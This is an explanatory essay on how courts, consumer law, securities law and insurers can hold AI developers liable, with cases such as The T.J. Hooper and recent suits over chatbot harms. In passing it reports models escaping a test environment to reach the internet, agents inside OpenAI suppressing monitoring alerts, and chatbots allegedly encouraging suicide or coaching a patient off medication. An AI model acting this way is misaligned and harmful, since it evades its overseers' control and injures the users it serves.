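A person injured by an AI system can ask a court to judge the developer by a standard the developer didn't write, even if no legislature has passed an AI safety law. In the United States, the usual claim is negligence. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty to be careful, that it took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in its position, and that this caused the injury. No statute spells out this standard of care for AI developers, so judges and juries have to work it out after something has gone wrong.

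### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A radio forecast had warned of strong winds, and four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast. The crews of the Montrose and the Hooper missed the warning because the only radios on board were the captains' own, which didn't work. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could say it had done what nearly every other company did.

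The appeals court still held the owner liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

Hand didn't strictly need to go that far, because he found no settled custom. Some tugs had radios and some didn't. In that situation, he wrote, a court can at least say that those who thought the device necessary were right. This narrower point could matter more for AI. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If another company's model escaped because nobody was monitoring it, a victim could point to OpenAI's system as evidence that the precaution was practical. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the tugboat case that even voluntary standards for AI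 already carry some legal force.

When California sued over the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but Hand's opinion would count directly against it as a defence to negligence.

### Hand's formula and the $40 million precaution

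Hand later suggested how to decide which precautions are reasonable. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and with him on board, nearby tugs could have saved it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand reduced the barge company's compensation for that reason. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it skips a precaution when

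B < P × L

Lawyers and economists now usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. For the $40 million round of testing that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, B is $40 million and PL is $100 million. A developer that skipped the testing would therefore be negligent, even if every rival skipped it too.

The answer changes if the testing lowers the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster that finely. The answer also depends on what counts as a burden. If the delay sends $60 million in profit to a rival and a court adds that to B, the two sides are equal and the developer is no longer careless. Courts have good reason to leave out the lost profit, because counting it would let an industry use its own race to excuse carelessness.

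Hand conceded that the three quantities in his formula can rarely be measured, and American jurors are usually told to consider what a reasonable person would have done instead of applying the formula. After hearing evidence from both sides, a dozen members of the public decide how careful the company should have been.

### What ordinary users expect

Injured people can also sue under product liability law, which can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if it was careful. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, considering whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. Many states require the plaintiff to identify that safer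 design. California accepts either test, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design.

The consumer expectations test suits some complaints about chatbots. Jurors can tell without an engineer's help that people don't expect a homework helper to encourage a teenager's suicide. But they would struggle to say how often an ordinary user expects a biological weapons filter to fail, and California's supreme court reserves the test for matters that everyday experience can settle. AI agents fall somewhere between these cases. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight surely doesn't expect it to break into the airline's computers, but may have no idea how often to expect it to misread an instruction.

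The test makes the public's expectations part of the law, but not quite in the sense that pollsters measure them. The 94% of Australians who expected AI to be as safe as flying were probably describing what they wanted, while a jury has to decide what users assume they are getting. People who distrust AI companies, as most Americans do, may assume they are getting something unreliable, and a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes lowers expectations further. The test could therefore become easier for a company to pass as its reputation gets worse.

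The risk-benefit test doesn't have this weakness, and a developer's own documents can help identify a safer design. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after reducing her seizure medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan to cut the dose to zero over about 25 days. In OpenAI's published Model Spec, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has lower authority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI can answer that copying a song is easier to define than giving medical advice, and that a flat ban would also block useful answers. A jury would have to weigh these arguments.

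For an agent, the safer design might mean a better-sealed test environment or access to fewer passwords. California also bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. But product liability fits the Hugging Face breach badly, and negligence fits it better, because OpenAI was testing the models when they escaped, not supplying them to a customer.

#### Is a chatbot a product?

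Courts have usually treated software as a service, and so outside the strict liability rules for products, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI is relying on this distinction in Florida, where it told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", as Field (2026) puts it in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

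Another Florida federal judge has already rejected a similar argument, at least provisionally. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A new European Union directive settles the matter for products sold after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and calls a product defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect".

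Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing for negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Developers also have a free-speech argument against liability. In 1988 two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had led them to think were safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because it feared silencing authors who write on practical subjects. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, warns that broad liability would lead developers to stop their models from answering useful questions about health or home repairs.

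The warning is persuasive when a chatbot gives one wrong fact, but less so when it spends weeks adjusting a plan to a person's symptoms, which is more like practicing medicine than publishing an encyclopedia. FIRE accepts that the argument may not cover everything AI does, including the actions agents take in the world.

### The lawsuits against chatbot makers

By July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had guided people towards suicide or other harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). A California court has grouped many of them under one judge for pretrial work. The original order covered twelve suits, whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, 2026, *California Superior Court Consolidates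 Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*).

The main cases over deaths stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A Character.AI chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The judge let most claims proceed; the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms |
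| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old to kill himself | OpenAI denies it and blames his misuse of ChatGPT |
| Two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT worsened the mental illness of a man who killed his mother and himself | A federal judge refused to pause one suit while the state case continues |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed two people | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended claims |
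| Habib v. OpenAI | OpenAI's negligence led to a 15-year-old's death | The plaintiffs sued in October 2026 |
| Wan v. OpenAI | ChatGPT coached a patient off her epilepsy medication | The parents sued in October 2026 |

None of these rulings decided whether a chatbot caused anyone's death. The federal judge in the Soelberg case decided only that the state case might not resolve every issue before him, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge in Garcia's case assumed her allegations were true when he or she let the claims proceed, as judges do at that stage, and the case settled before a jury could test them.

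The Wan case shows how much can remain uncertain even when chat records survive. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found a low level of the drug in her body. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* (2026) notes that neither finding establishes OpenAI's legal responsibility. By the family's own account, ChatGPT recommended medical supervision before it allegedly produced the plan. OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and says its newer models are better at recognising when somebody needs urgent care.

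The dispute in the shooting cases is about duty as much as cause. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. British Columbia's government, by contrast, has sued OpenAI over a school shooting there for failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. If courts accept a duty to report, developers will have to read more of their users' conversations and report more people to the police, which many users would dislike.

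Courts can sometimes act before the worst harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. Her lawyers' complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which is usually brought against people who lend a car or a gun to somebody they should know is dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order changed little for the company.

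Other suits don't involve physical harm. In July a judge refused to dismiss a claim by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck that Google's AI had defamed him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Using a company's promises against it

A published safety framework can help either side in a lawsuit. A developer that followed its framework can offer that as evidence of reasonable care, and the evidence is stronger if the framework matches what careful rivals do. It isn't conclusive, because neither a company nor a whole industry can set its own legal standard. A developer that ignored its framework will have to explain why it once thought the precaution it skipped was necessary.

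Promises also matter under the laws against deceiving consumers, which state attorneys general can enforce without proving that anybody died. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general cite a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say OpenAI didn't keep, and the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that it claimed for its app. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

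Florida sued OpenAI in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman held personally liable. California's suit over the Hugging Face breach seeks $2,500 per violation, better monitoring, and secure test environments, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so at $2,500 each, a million misled customers could cost a company $2.5 billion.

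Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company that sells shares in the United States can be liable for a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. If the statement is in the documents for a public offering, the buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Boeing did not admit or deny the charges. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, now runs the same risk with what it tells investors about safety. The money would go to shareholders, though, and not to anyone its models had hurt.

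#### Does this discourage companies from promising much?

Judges generally dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "safety is at the heart of what we do", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A plaintiff can try to disprove a specific commitment such as "we pause within 30 minutes".

Being open about safety problems also carries a risk for developers. The Associated Press reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used OpenAI's own reports against it, including its disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But Bonta also accused OpenAI of hiding the true extent of the problem, so publishing nothing would hardly have been safer for the company.

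Deception law favors a company that promises nothing, but negligence law largely removes that advantage. A developer without a framework still owes reasonable care, and a victim can use its rivals' frameworks as evidence of what that care involves. California and New York also require large developers to publish something. A legislature that wanted more detailed promises could protect a company from liability for missing a target it had set in good faith, if the company promptly disclosed the failure. Victims could still sue over the injury itself.

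The Kierans paper argues that good records can also pay for themselves. It cites nuclear security research, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk reduced its exposure to lawsuits and made insurance easier to get. Regulators already require much of this paperwork from nuclear operators, so the saving may be smaller for a company that has to start from nothing.

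### What insurers can do

Unlike a court, an insurer can press a developer to take precautions before anyone gets hurt, and it has a reason to do so if it will have to pay for a disaster. It can inspect the company, refuse to cover it, or charge less if it takes precautions. If a policy would pay out $1 billion after a disaster, testing that cuts the risk by one percentage point saves the insurer $10 million on average, and it could pass that saving on as a lower premium.

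Insurers have so far been cautious about AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Insurers that use these clauses have no reason to inspect the risks they exclude.

AI accidents are hard to insure partly because insurers lack past losses to calculate from, which time may cure. The lasting problem is that many businesses could have accidents at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million AI accident. If the accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect to pay for about ten a year, or $100 million, and will hardly ever pay for more than twenty. But if all 1,000 use the same model and a single flaw affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same,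 but few insurers could survive the bad year. Since a few developers supply most of the world's AI, many AI risks would be linked in this way.

Governments can require companies to carry insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and the operators' shared contributions bring the total to roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, so a comparable American accident would leave victims or Congress to pay most of the cost.

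### Limiting liability for certified developers

Kierans and colleagues propose adopting the liability cap as well as the insurance. A federal body would certify developers that met documentation and safety requirements, and their liability would be capped. Certification would be voluntary, but the cap would give companies a reason to apply. Other proposals offer a legal defence instead of a cap. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model.

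Supporters can reasonably say that companies would then submit to inspection without a mandate that Congress may never pass, and would know in advance what the law required of them. At present, a developer learns whether its precautions were good enough only from a jury's verdict, and the answer may differ from state to state.

The cap could weaken developers' incentive to take precautions. If liability for the $10 billion disaster stops at $1 billion, the developer would again save only $10 million on average from the $40 million round of testing. The bargain works only if the certificate requires that testing and every other precaution that liability would have encouraged, including those nobody had thought of when the certifier wrote its rules. A complete defence would also undo the tugboat ruling for certified companies, because a court couldn't hold them liable even if the certifier's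 standard had lagged behind the available precautions.

Auditors have no agreed standard to apply, so capping certified developers' liability now would give up a known protection in exchange for a certificate of unknown value. It would be safer for courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise. A developer that had hidden anything important from the certifier would lose this presumption.

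### Where liability fails

A lawsuit can meet all three conditions for accountability. Plaintiffs can demand the developer's internal documents and question its employees under oath, the court applies a standard the developer didn't choose, and the developer has to obey the judgment. But a secret settlement can end the process at any point, and some harms never reach a court that could do anything about them.

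#### Proving the cause

The victim must usually show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This can be hard to prove, because troubled people sometimes harm themselves without a chatbot's encouragement, and patients with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine. A terrorist might consult three companies' models, a textbook and a friend, and leave no record of which one mattered. When a criminal does the harm, the developer can also argue that the crime was the real cause. Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear operator with inadequate security remains liable for what intruders do, and they would hold AI companies responsible for misuse in the same way.

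The EU's new product liability directive lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. American courts can award punitive damages in the cases victims can prove to make up for the cases they can't. If only one victim in ten can prove a claim, a company that pays that victim ten times the loss bears the full cost of its carelessness. That is close to the limit, because the Supreme Court has said punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damage will rarely be constitutional.

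#### Harms larger than the company

Even the largest disaster can do no worse to a company than bankrupt it, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The Hugging Face breach might be an example, because it did limited damage but the same failure in a more capable model might have done a great deal.

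Punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe would make developers pay for the danger while they still have the money. But the award would have to reflect a catastrophe that could be thousands of times larger than the actual loss, and the Supreme Court's limit on punitive damages seems to rule that out unless a legislature authorises it. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and the best forecasters' estimates of such probabilities differ several-fold.

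#### Harms no court could repair

Damages would mean little after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and after extinction there would be nobody to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a developer from taking such risks. The only useful remedy is a court order made beforehand, like the one Bonta is seeking in California. The judge there would still have to decide which safeguards were good enough, with no agreed technical standard and with most of the evidence coming from OpenAI and each side's hired experts.
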